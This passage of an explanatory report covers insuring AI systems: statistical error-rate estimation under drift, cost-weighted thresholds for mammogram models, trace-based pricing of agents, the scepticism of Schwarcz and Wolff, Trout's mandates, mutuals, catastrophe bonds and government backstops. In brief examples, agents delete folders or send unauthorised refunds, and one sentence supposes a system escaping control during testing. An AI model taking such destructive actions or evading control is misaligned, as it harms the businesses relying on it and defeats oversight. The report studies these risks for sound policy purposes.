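Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 test batteries were nearly new and the other 2,000 were old. The model made 80 errors on the nearly new batteries, a rate of 1%, and 120 on the old ones, a rate of 6%. Drift could raise the overall error rate from 2% to 4% in several ways.

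In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes. As the first generation of electric cars reaches the second-hand market, old batteries might go from 20% to 60% of the total. The model is no worse at judging either kind, but its overall error rate becomes

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%

Inverse conformal prediction can correct for this by weighting the test cases. Old batteries are three times as common as they were in the test, so each old test battery counts three times, and each nearly new one counts as half. The 200 errors become 80 × 0.5 + 120 × 3 = 400, or 4% of 10,000. The insurer can work this out without measuring another battery, but it needs to know the future mix, which it can only forecast at the start of a policy year.

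In concept drift, the relation between input and answer changes. A manufacturer might update its charging software so that readings that used to come from a healthy battery now come from a worn one. If the error rate on nearly new batteries rose from 1% to 3.5% and the mix stayed the same, the overall rate would again be 4%. But the inputs look the same as before, so all the weights stay at 1 and the estimate stays at about 2%. The theorem's first condition has failed, and the insurer won't find out until someone measures more batteries.

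A battery with a new chemistry breaks the second condition. The insurer weights each kind of battery by its share in use divided by its share in the test, and because the new kind was not in the test, the insurer would have to divide by zero. Each of these changes could lead to the same $750,000 claim, but weighting helps only with the covariate shift. The two conditions matter even more for catastrophic risks, where an attacker may look for inputs that nobody tested.

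Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee applies to the average over cases, not to each input. If a dealer buys only old batteries, 6% of the estimates will be wrong, although the vendor's 2% is correct as an average. Singh and colleagues criticise an earlier method, published by Prinster, Liu and Saria in 2022, for treating the average as if it applied to each case. They cite a proof that no method can give a guarantee for each case without further assumptions about the data.

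Controlling the average within groups is a partial remedy, because someone has to think of the right groups in advance. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) controls the average within user-defined groups to protect rare or high-stakes cases that an overall average can hide. In the battery example, the vendor could give one guarantee for old batteries and another for nearly new ones.

### How accurate the estimates were

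Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data so that they could compare its results with the true failure rate. The models had to predict a number that averaged about 85, and a prediction off by more than 10 counted as a failure. The researchers used four kinds of model and datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, and repeated each experiment 100 times with different random splits of the data. The models' average error ranged from 4.42 for a polynomial regression to 7.46 for a linear regression.

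For every model and dataset size, the method slightly overestimated the failure rate on average, as the theorem predicts. The version that retrains the model many times came closest to the true rate. The simpler version's estimates varied more between trials, especially with little data. The paper charts these gaps but doesn't give the numbers.

Singh and colleagues then changed the mix of inputs after training the polynomial model. With a small change, all versions remained conservative. As the change grew, the unweighted versions began to underestimate the failure rate. The weighted versions remained conservative on average, but their estimates became much more variable when the change was large. The researchers gave the method the exact weights, which an insurer would have to estimate, and did not simulate concept drift.

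In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to models that choose between categories. They tested it on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers102, ImageNet and Places365. The models included several neural network designs and older methods based on decision trees.

A classifier usually attaches a probability to each answer. An insurer could average those probabilities to estimate how often the classifier will be right, though classifiers tend to be overconfident. Calibration methods correct for this by comparing the stated probabilities with actual results. The study compared inverse conformal prediction with three such methods and with the raw probabilities.

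No method was best on every dataset. Inverse conformal prediction generally gave the best estimates of the error rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers102. On ImageNet and Places365, which have more categories, it overestimated the error rate by more than some other methods did. Histogram binning, which groups predictions by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group, gave the best estimates on those two datasets. Another calibration method, isotonic regression, was often accurate but tended to underestimate the error rate, which is more dangerous for an insurer than overestimating it.

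Inverse conformal prediction also held up well with fewer calibration cases, whereas isotonic regression was only half as accurate on Places365 with 2,500 cases as with 7,500. This matters to insurers because a start-up may not have many labelled cases to offer.

There is no proof that the classification version is conservative. In regression, the insurer looks for an interval that fits inside the tolerance. Such an interval misses the correct answer at least as often as the tolerance does, so any resulting error in the estimate overstates the risk. A classifier's answer is a single label, so no smaller set can fit inside it. Ghandwani and colleagues therefore use the smallest conformal set that contains the label. This set may include other labels, so it can contain the correct answer more often than the classifier gives it, and the estimated error rate could be too low. In the experiments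 this rarely happened. The researchers conclude that the method was conservative throughout, although for CIFAR-100 they say only that it was conservative for most models.

Most of these classifiers were far less reliable than a product with a 2% error rate. When a model had to give a single answer, its error rate ranged from 12.2% for a neural network on CIFAR-10 to 97.9% for a tree-based model on Flowers102. Underestimating the error rate by two percentage points matters little when a model is wrong a quarter of the time, but it would make the battery model's error rate appear to be zero. The study leaves drift to future research.

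### When one kind of error costs more

The battery guarantee pays $500 for any error, but in many applications one kind of error costs much more than another. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki give the example of a model that reads mammograms. A false alarm costs about $1,200 in further tests, while a missed cancer can lead to a malpractice payment of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Such a model gives each mammogram a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a doctor will investigate. Operators often choose the threshold that gives the highest share of correct answers. In screening, where the study assumes that 0.8% of women have cancer, a model that called everyone healthy would be right 99.2% of the time. The most accurate threshold does little better, flagging one mammogram in 10,000 and finding about 1% of the cancers.

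Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki argue that the operator should minimise the tail loss instead. They prove that the best threshold is then the point at which the probability of cancer equals

cost of false alarms ÷ (cost of false alarms + cost of missed cancers)

with both costs taken from the worst scenarios. In the worst 5% of their screening scenarios, a missed cancer costs 82 times as much as a false alarm. The model should therefore flag any mammogram with at least a 1 in 83 chance of cancer, or 1.2%. Maximising accuracy puts the cut-off at 50%.

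The researchers tested this rule in simulations based on malpractice statistics, with 1,000 cost scenarios for each setting. For a screening service with 50,000 examinations a year, choosing the threshold for accuracy made the tail loss 77% higher than under their rule. For a clinic examining women with symptoms or earlier abnormal results, it was 297% higher. But under their rule, the screening service would have to investigate about 7,700 false alarms a year and would still miss around 130 cancers.

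The study proposes that insurers make the safer threshold a condition of cover. An insurer could require logs showing the score and threshold used for each decision, and refuse claims from decisions made at any other threshold. The study expresses the contract's value to the policyholder as a share of the tail loss under the required threshold.

| Policyholder's previous threshold | Screening | Diagnostic clinic |
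|---|---|---|
| Already minimised tail loss | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Maximised accuracy | 5.7% | 105.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a rounded figure of 7–8% for the gains of firms that had already chosen well. The tail loss for the diagnostic clinic is about $10 million, so its 105.3% gain is worth about $10.5 million a year. Almost all of that gain comes from changing the threshold, which the clinic could do without buying insurance. A screening service that had previously minimised its average loss would lose 4.2%, because the extra false alarms would cost more than the reduction in tail loss would save. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore recommend some flexibility for such firms.

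The 7–8% gains also depend on a strong assumption, that the firm must hold capital against its AI liability. The premium is higher than expected claims, so a firm with a good threshold benefits only because insurance lets it hold less capital. No capital rule exists for AI liability, so the researchers used one from banking. A software vendor that doesn't have to hold capital might gain nothing.

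The same study calculates how long a policy should last if a model gradually gets worse. A short policy requires frequent reviews and retraining, while a long one lets the risk grow beyond what the premium assumed. If the model's ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue declined by about 10% a year, the best time to renew the screening policy would be after 25 months. Much faster decline would shorten that to 11.5 months, close to Munich Re's one-year term. The calculation assumes steady decline, so it would not have helped with the sudden change in hotel bookings that disrupted Munich Re's fraud detector in 2020.

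### Pricing agents by what they do

Errors by AI agents are harder to price because agents take actions such as editing code, changing databases and sending messages. Deleting a folder might cost nothing on a test machine but ruin a business on a live one, and both would count the same in the agent's overall error rate.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) proposes that insurers price each combination of customer, task and trace (the record of an agent's actions). Software first sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores each action for how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an agent that only reads files scores zero, however many it opens.

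The insurer combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim. The premium is the expected claim with a loading, plus a charge for tail loss, much as in Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's formula. The insurer also uses completed traces to help set the price. While the agent is working, the insurer can use the trace so far to pause the agent before a dangerous action.

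The first test of this pricing method used 25,000 simulated tasks. When every customer of the same product paid the same price, the price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Using traces and customer details to set prices reduced the average difference to $569. The single price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by as much as $55,000. This could lead to adverse selection, in which overcharged customers cancel their policies and the insurer has to raise the price for the riskier ones who stay.

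On 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, accurate prices alone did not reduce the tail loss. It fell by 72% when the system also stopped risky actions for review, which meant reviewing 18.8% of tasks. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same result but had to check 51.3% of tasks.

The $569 is weaker evidence than a price based on actual claims would be, because insurers have no claims history for AI agents. Xu and colleagues instead wrote rules to assign a loss to each trace, then measured how well their prices matched those losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels, which suggests that the rules are reasonable, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the risk score reached 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

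*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) also starts from operational failures. It simulates firms with and without AI insurance. If an agent botches a file clean-up, for example, the firm bears the cost of lost files, repairs and interrupted work. Insurance pays part of that cost if the incident is serious enough, up to the policy limit.

Trout and colleagues recommend using an agent's scores on performance tests in place of claims data, with adjustments for the agent's design and safeguards. They doubt that past claims will ever be a good guide, because the length of the tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. Ge and Zhu hope that uncertainty will fade with experience, but this may be more likely for a stable diagnostic model than for a frontier agent.

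Detailed traces don't solve correlated loss either. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faully model update will cost every policyholder $100,000, and that losses otherwise average $100 each. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy never falls below about $9,900, however many customers the insurer has. They conclude that this layer of risk needs policy limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support.

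They also restrict their method to agents with a defined role, such as translation or code review, whose tasks and permissions have clear bounds. Under their theorem, the number of past cases an insurer needs grows with the number of features it has to track, and a narrow role keeps both numbers manageable. A general-purpose agent can do too many different things for its past tasks to be a reliable guide to the next one. The researchers exclude agents that improve themselves or set themselves new goals, and say coverage for these should wait for narrower roles, explicit caps or public governance of the risk.

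## The view that insurance prices will say little about AI safety

An insurer can price insurance for a battery model because it can test the model and count the mistakes. In an August 2025 paper, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, argued against relying on insurance prices to measure and improve AI safety. Some people hope that a careful developer would pay a lower premium than a careless one, so the price would show how safe each company is and reward it for improving. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes mostly from cyber insurance, where the US government once had the same hope.

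### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have sometimes made dangerous activities safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the examples of fire insurers who encouraged brick building in 18th-century Philadelphia and American car insurers who paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. In 2012 the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue built a general argument on cases like these. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the Cato Institute's condensed version of their paper, starts from the fact that regulating behaviour takes a lot of information. Government regulators have no particular advantage in getting that information and aren't paid by results, whereas an insurer that misjudges its customers loses money.

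Schwarcz and another insurance scholar, Kenneth Abraham, replied in 2022. They accept that insurers inspect their customers and set deductibles, but they point out that insurance creates much of the carelessness these measures are meant to correct. A factory might have 10 accidents a year without insurance, 14 after it buys a policy and becomes less careful, and 11 once the insurer starts inspecting it. The inspections prevent three accidents a year, but the factory still has one more than it had without insurance. Trout, who defends regulation by insurance, also counts it as a success only if harm falls below the uninsured level.

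Avraham and Porat (2023) take a harsher view in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, arguing that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping the world risky, because nobody buys cover against a danger that has disappeared. They agree that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers have fewer accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff's case requires only that insurers find safety hard to measure and have little to gain from trying.

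### What an insurer can see

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Insurers were supposed to learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts to firms that adopted them, and update the terms every year. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers instead sent out long questionnaires asking, for instance, whether a firm encrypted its data. A firm could truthfully answer yes even if the encryption was badly set up. Because the answers revealed little, most insurers based their prices on a firm's revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security could pay the same premium as a careless competitor of the same size.

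An insurer could send its own experts, but that costs money and annoys customers. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that brokers and clients press for quick, easy assessments, and an insurer that asks too much may lose the client to a less demanding competitor.

Past claims were also a poor guide to future losses, because firms kept many attacks quiet and attackers changed their methods. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers. Even an insurer's own files may not record which safeguards a victim had, because the lawyers overseeing the investigation sometimes worry that such a record would help someone sue.

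Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Few insurers employ people who could examine a developer's systems, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, only 20% of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. Some harm may never be traceable to AI. For example, if a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out.

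The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives a similar account of the market a year later in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It says insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls customers describe exist.

This part of the argument applies well to liability cover but not to the error rates in performance guarantees. Munich Re examines each model before insuring it, and CSIS lists Munich Re's cover for a mortgage-screening tool among the few exceptions to insurers' general retreat. Schwarcz and Wolff also make an exception for guarantees. They accept that insurers may be able to predict AI losses in narrow fields where companies have used the technology for some time, and they expect self-driving car crashes to be fairly easy to model. But they add that guarantees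 don't address the safety risks that people want liability insurance to price.

The distinction is sound, because an insurer assessing whether a general-purpose model would help someone make a biological weapon would have no past disasters to count. It would have to rely on the developer's answers and its own judgement, much as cyber insurers did. Ordinary guarantees also require judgement, since the insurer has to estimate the chance of drift.

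When insurers can measure how careful their customers are, they can sometimes make them more careful. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for risks where insurers can't monitor how careful their customers are.

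### Excluded losses and lost customers

Cyber insurers also faced correlated losses, because many of their customers depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Many insurers responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and by limiting how much cover they sold. Schwarcz and Wolff predicted that insurers would treat AI the same way. CSIS reports that by April 2026, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

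Exclusions also keep premiums from reflecting some differences between developers. One developer might have strong safeguards against biological misuse while another of the same size has almost none. If both developers' liability policies exclude biological attacks, an insurer has no reason to charge the second more for its weaker safeguards.

A performance guarantee leaves out the same losses without needing an exclusion, because it pays only when the model misses a promised metric. A model could meet its promised accuracy all year and still help someone carry out an attack.

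Even an insurer that knew how to make a developer safer might not profit from doing so. If it spends $60,000 on engineers who fix a weakness in the developer's systems, expected claims might fall from $300,000 a year to $200,000. The insurer hopes to recover its money by keeping next year's premium somewhat above the new expected claims, but a rival that spent nothing on the repair can charge less and take the customer. Trout credits this point to Abraham and Schwarcz, and adds that the developer might decide it no longer needs insurance. An insurer can also be sued if its safety advice turns out to be bad.

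Some evidence suggests that competition matters in this way. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover for nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants regularly. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) goes further and claims that the usual obstacles, including the loss of benefits to competitors, don't arise when insurers cover very rare and very large losses.

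Insurers that sell performance guarantees also compete, so a vendor that improved its model after Munich Re's review could move to another insurer when the one-year policy ended. The problem is less serious here because the vendor's customers already give it a good reason to reduce errors. Work on preventing engineered epidemics needs an outside incentive more, and a competitive insurance market may not supply one.

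### Legal risk and technical risk

Liability insurers have a further way to reduce claims, which is to make their customers harder to sue. In a simple case, the expected cost of a claim is

chance of harm × chance that the firm must pay × damages

An insurer's expected cost depends partly on the technical risk, the chance that the AI system hurts someone, and the legal risk, the chance that the firm has to pay for the harm. If a developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing $10 million of damage, and would have to pay in half of such cases, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. Better safeguards might halve the chance of harm, and better lawyers might halve the chance of having to pay. Either would reduce the expected cost to $50,000. If the safeguards cost $30,000 and the lawyers cost $10,000, the insurer saves more by hiring the lawyers. An outsider who saw the premium fall couldn't tell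 whether safeguards or lawyers had caused it.

Insurers have acted this way before. A 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh, which Trout cites, found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims focused on teaching them how to avoid lawsuits. In cyber insurance, Trout writes, the lawyers an insurer provides after an attack have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The victim then knows less about how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers might likewise demand safeguards that look good in court but do little for safety.

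A performance guarantee mostly avoids this problem. If a fraud detector misses its promised catch rate, a lawyer can dispute which cases count but can do little to change the result. The problem still applies to Armilla's liability policy and to the version of aiSure that covers discrimination and copyright lawsuits, because the amount owed under both depends on legal claims.

Trout agrees that insurers' preference for lawyers is a danger. He suggests no-fault liability for AI catastrophes, under which a developer would have to pay for certain harms even if nobody could prove it was negligent. This would greatly reduce the value of hiding evidence. His example is workers' compensation in the United States. In the 1910s, lawmakers made employers responsible for injuries, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery also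 contributed, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to insurers.

Courts often decide whether a firm was negligent by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering the whole industry could therefore benefit from keeping standards low. It might even oppose a developer that tried to raise them, since this would make the insurer's other customers look negligent.

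### Trout's reply

Trout's main answer to Schwarcz and Wolff is that a crude premium can still reduce harm. He relies on a distinction from the economics of accidents between care, meaning how cautiously someone does a thing, and activity, meaning how much of it they do. A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by driving more carefully or by driving fewer miles:

expected harm = amount of activity × expected harm per unit of activity

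An insurer that can't judge how careful a developer is can assume the industry's average number of accidents per task and still charge by the number of tasks. Suppose it charges every developer $2 per 1,000 tasks its AI agents perform. A developer whose agents perform 500 million tasks a year pays $1 million. If it doubles the number of tasks, it pays $2 million. If it instead halves the number of accidents per task, it still pays $1 million, so the premium gives it a reason to limit its activity but no reason to take more care.

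The price of the battery guarantee depends on both the number of estimates and the quality of maintenance. Increasing the estimates from 100,000 to 200,000 a year would raise the expected payout for drift from $37,500 to $75,000, while better maintenance would lower it by making drift less likely.

Trout thinks that charging for activity alone would do some good, because companies racing for market share are probably releasing products faster and more widely than is good for society. This is plausible, but it depends on what the policy covers. If the policy excludes catastrophes, the $2 includes nothing for them, and the developer can expand without paying for the additional danger. Sales and customer use are also imperfect measures of dangerous activity, since a system that escaped control during internal testing would have earned no revenue and performed no tasks for customers. A flat charge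 is also the same for the most careful developer, whose expansion might be the least harmful.

Insurers can also refuse to cover firms that lack certain precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity alongside a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Such a requirement encourages care even when the premium doesn't. Outsiders also learn a little from it, since an insured developer has presumably met the standard, but they can't tell whether the developer barely passed or did much more.

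Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would know which precautions to require or could check that firms had put them in place properly. Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, since they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on several basic controls. He adds that insurers can test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. CSIS, however, says that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers not only price risk but also get customers to reduce it.

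Trout concedes that the difficulty of pricing each frontier developer's risk is "undeniable" and that without such prices insurers lose an important tool for encouraging care. He notes that a government agency would struggle too, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies, and suggests that a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, could borrow those companies' engineers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market, though he says that he finished the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it.

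A growing market wouldn't settle the disagreement. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about whether insurers can cover AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and they point out that American cyber insurance has become a $16.6 billion business. Abraham was also one of the two sceptics of 2022. The two positions are compatible because an insurer can make money by charging each group of customers enough to pay for its average losses, without finding out which customers in the group are the most careful.

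## The view that insurers can cover AI catastrophes

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude the largest AI risks. Other researchers believe insurers could cover part of these risks, and have proposed two ways to do this. In the first, insurers would learn to cover everyday AI failures, then apply the same skills to catastrophes. In the second, a law would require AI developers to buy separate catastrophe insurance, because its proponents think the market won't provide it on its own.

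Cristian Trout has argued for both. He is the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), which starts from everyday failures, and he argued for compulsory cover in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025). Both papers disclose that he works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Three of his 36 co-authors on the July paper also work there, and several others work for insurers or the insurance broker Aon, so their employers would gain from a larger market too. The July paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

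### From everyday failures to catastrophes

Trout and colleagues call insurance for businesses that build or use AI agents the "proving ground" for insuring the developers of the underlying models against tail risks. Suppose an online shop's AI agent mistakenly sends out $200,000 in refunds. The insurer pays the claim, finds out what went wrong, and tells its other policyholders to limit how much their agents can spend. After many such claims, the insurer has a record of incidents, a set of tests, and engineers who know how agents fail. Those engineers could later examine a frontier developer's safeguards.

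The paper lists eight things that insurers need to build: shared incident data, models of possible catastrophes, safety standards, clear contracts, and methods for assessing customers, setting prices, monitoring risks and handling claims. Several of them work only in combination. For example, an insurer can't enforce an exclusion for losses caused by a fault in someone else's model unless the policyholder's logs show where the error began, and few policyholders will keep such logs unless a standard requires them. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to build all eight together, and predict that if this happens, a business could buy billions of dollars of cover for its AI agents by 2030.

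Trout and colleagues distrust old claims as a guide to AI, so they reject the usual method of starting with low limits and raising them as claims accumulate. This makes their argument more careful than the view that insurers will collect data until they can price a disaster. They also think insurers could learn faster about AI than about other industries. They estimate that developing an AI agent, putting it into use and learning from the results takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car and 50 for a nuclear plant.

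Anaesthesia is one of the best precedents for this view. American malpractice insurers pooled their claims records with the anaesthetists' professional society, which used them to write safer procedures. Doctors who adopted the procedures paid 15–25% less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Ordinary claims handling helped to prevent the worst outcomes as well as the minor ones, but insurers already had records of the worst outcomes because patients had been dying under anaesthesia for years. They have no comparable records of biological attacks planned with AI, and claims for minor errors such as mistaken refunds wouldn't provide them.

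The everyday market won't supply much of the money for AI catastrophes either. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for those that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the big model providers, along with any AI catastrophes that existing policies cover without mentioning them. These exclusions would protect insurers from bankruptcy but also keep the most relevant losses out of the claims data. Trout and colleagues add that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. Skill in testing and monitoring AI systems is the main thing that could carry over from everyday insurance to catastrophe insurance.

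Trout and colleagues want to start early because of what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many insurers had covered terrorism without charging properly for it, and after the attacks they excluded it. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so planes stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped until the government stepped in. Deaths and property damage made up only about $56 billion of the roughly $150 billion in American losses, and much of the rest came from fear and its effects on spending. Trout and colleagues worry that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way.

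### Trout's two mandates

In a 2025 paper, Trout explains why catastrophe cover might not develop even if the everyday market does well. A developer that buys an expensive policy has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The fastest-growing developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and they are the least likely to want insurance. Insurers dislike new risks with no claims history and almost no case law. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers will do little to reduce AI harm unless many other conditions are met.

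A law could require developers to buy cover, but Trout thinks a badly designed law would achieve almost nothing. He compares two designs.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
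| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Eligible insurers | Any, including captives | Financially strong insurers, but no captives that insure only their parent company |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers under the broad mandate. Most would charge a rough price and adjust it as claims came in. Businesses would at least learn which of their policies covered AI. But insurers would almost certainly exclude losses from weapons of mass destruction and failures of critical infrastructure, as they already do in other policies.

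The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. If Microsoft used one, a $100 million claim would move money from one part of Microsoft to another, and no outsider would have checked Microsoft's safeguards first. A captive would also have little reason to fund safety research that helps the whole industry.

Banning the exclusions would help, but catastrophes would still be a small part of a policy written mainly for other risks. An industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group on catastrophes, and at worst would assign them to an employee who was already overloaded.

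The narrow mandate would require cover for catastrophes such as biological attacks, failures of critical infrastructure and disasters caused by many AI agents interacting. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few would sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at a premium rate of about 6–10%. A $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year. At typical cyber insurance rates of 0.05–0.5%, the same limit would cost at most $1.5 million. Trout expects that insurers would probably refuse to sell cover much above $500 million.

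A law requiring $2 billion of cover could therefore stop frontier development by accident, which Trout doesn't want. He suggests that policymakers encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to create a compulsory insurers' pool if they don't. Either one would probably be the only insurer in its market, so it could pay for a customer's safety improvements without then losing that customer to a cheaper rival. That risk discourages ordinary insurers from paying for them.

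The required cover would still be small compared with the losses from the worst disasters. A $2 billion limit is 4% of the $50 billion at which the July paper predicts private cover will run out. The stronger argument for the mandate is that it would create an institution with $2 billion at stake whose only job is to study and reduce these risks.

### Mutuals and compulsory pools

In a mutual, frontier developers would insure one another. Each would pay premiums into it, and it would pay the victims if a member caused a covered disaster. In good years it could return surplus money to members, so Trout expects it to be cheaper than an investor-owned insurer.

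A mutual would borrow engineers from its members and give those members a reason to inspect one another, since each would share the cost of another's accident. It could also fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone.

A mutual would do much less to spread risk, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose it had five members, each with a $2 billion limit and a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that used up the whole limit. If the disasters were independent, expected claims would be

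5 × 1% × $2 billion = $100 million a year

The standard deviation would be about $445 million, or 445% of expected claims, compared with 7% in Gen Re's example of 10,000 cyber policies. If each member paid $100 million in the first year and one of them then caused a disaster, the mutual would have $500 million to meet a $2 billion claim. It would have to get the other $1.5 billion from its members or from outside investors and reinsurers. Trout and colleagues accept that a mutual would need help from traditional insurers, though they don't expect those insurers to provide most of the money.

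If insurers refuse to sell coverage, regulators could make them share the risk through a compulsory pool, which American law calls a joint underwriting association. If 20 insurers each took 5% of a $2 billion policy, none could lose more than $100 million on it. Trout expects higher premiums and somewhat less work on prevention than with a mutual, but he still considers a pool an excellent second choice.

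Leung and colleagues discuss a different sort of reinsurance pool, in which insurers whose customers rely on the same model could share the correlated losses if it failed. The insurers would first have to agree on who could join and which incidents counted. Deciding what counts is harder for a faulty model update than for a terrorist attack, because the update's effects might appear gradually, in different products, and look like unrelated mistakes.

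### Catastrophe bonds

Insurance companies have limited capital, and catastrophe bonds bring in money from other investors. Suppose a mutual sells $500 million of three-year bonds. The investors' money goes into a trust, and the mutual pays them interest well above the normal rate. If no disaster meets the bond's definition within three years, they get their $500 million back. If one does, some or all of the money pays claims.

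The money behind a catastrophe bond is held in a trust, so it is there if the mutual needs it. This makes the bonds expensive, because the money in a trust can back only one policy, whereas a reinsurer can use the same capital to back many. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

A bond also needs a trigger. Earthquake bonds can use the earthquake's magnitude, but Leung and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for AI. For example, a bond that paid out when a major model was unavailable for 48 hours would pay for a long but harmless outage, but not for an attack that the model helped someone plan while it stayed online. This mismatch between payouts and losses, called basis risk, is also found in other forms of index insurance.

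Some researchers hope the price of such bonds would show what investors believe about catastrophic AI risk. If investors demanded seven percentage points of extra interest a year on a bond they would lose entirely in a disaster, they would probably be assuming a yearly risk below 7%, because part of the extra interest compensates them for bearing uncertainty. Unlike the premium for a performance guarantee, this price would depend directly on the chance of a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues are doubtful because AI developers know far more about their systems than bond investors do, so someone would still have to carry out a costly assessment before investors could judge the price.

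### Government backstops

Only a government can pay for the very largest disasters. It can offer a backstop, which is an advance promise to cover losses above a certain amount, so that private insurers can sell coverage below that amount without risking ruin. Trout and colleagues argue that governments already carry much of this risk, since they can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A formal promise would let them ask developers for fees, security measures or more openness in return. Governments could also give insurers summary scores that no private tester could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

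A government backstop risks creating moral hazard. The United States set one up for terrorism after 2001, and insurers returned to the market. The July paper calls this programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it led to moral hazard. It favours the American system for nuclear accidents, in which the industry pays a large amount before the government pays anything.

Leung and colleagues expect captives and mutuals to appear first, followed by reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds, and finally a government backstop. Private companies can set up a captive or mutual on their own, but a bond needs an agreed trigger and a backstop needs political support that may not exist until after a disaster. For the near term, Leung and colleagues predict more exclusions, lower limits for failures at model providers, and experiments with captives. Their forecast supports Trout's view that the law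 would have to intervene, since pure captives are the arrangement he most wants to prevent.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power also began with little accident data and a small chance of enormous losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into layers. According to Trout and colleagues, traditional insurers cover about the first $500 million. The nuclear industry then collectively pays up to about $13 billion, and the government backs both layers.

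Reactor operators pay for the industry's layer only after an accident. If an accident cost $5 billion, insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would share the other $4.5 billion. With 100 reactors and equal shares, that would be $45 million per reactor, including reactors whose operators had done nothing wrong. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The government has so far made a modest profit from the system.

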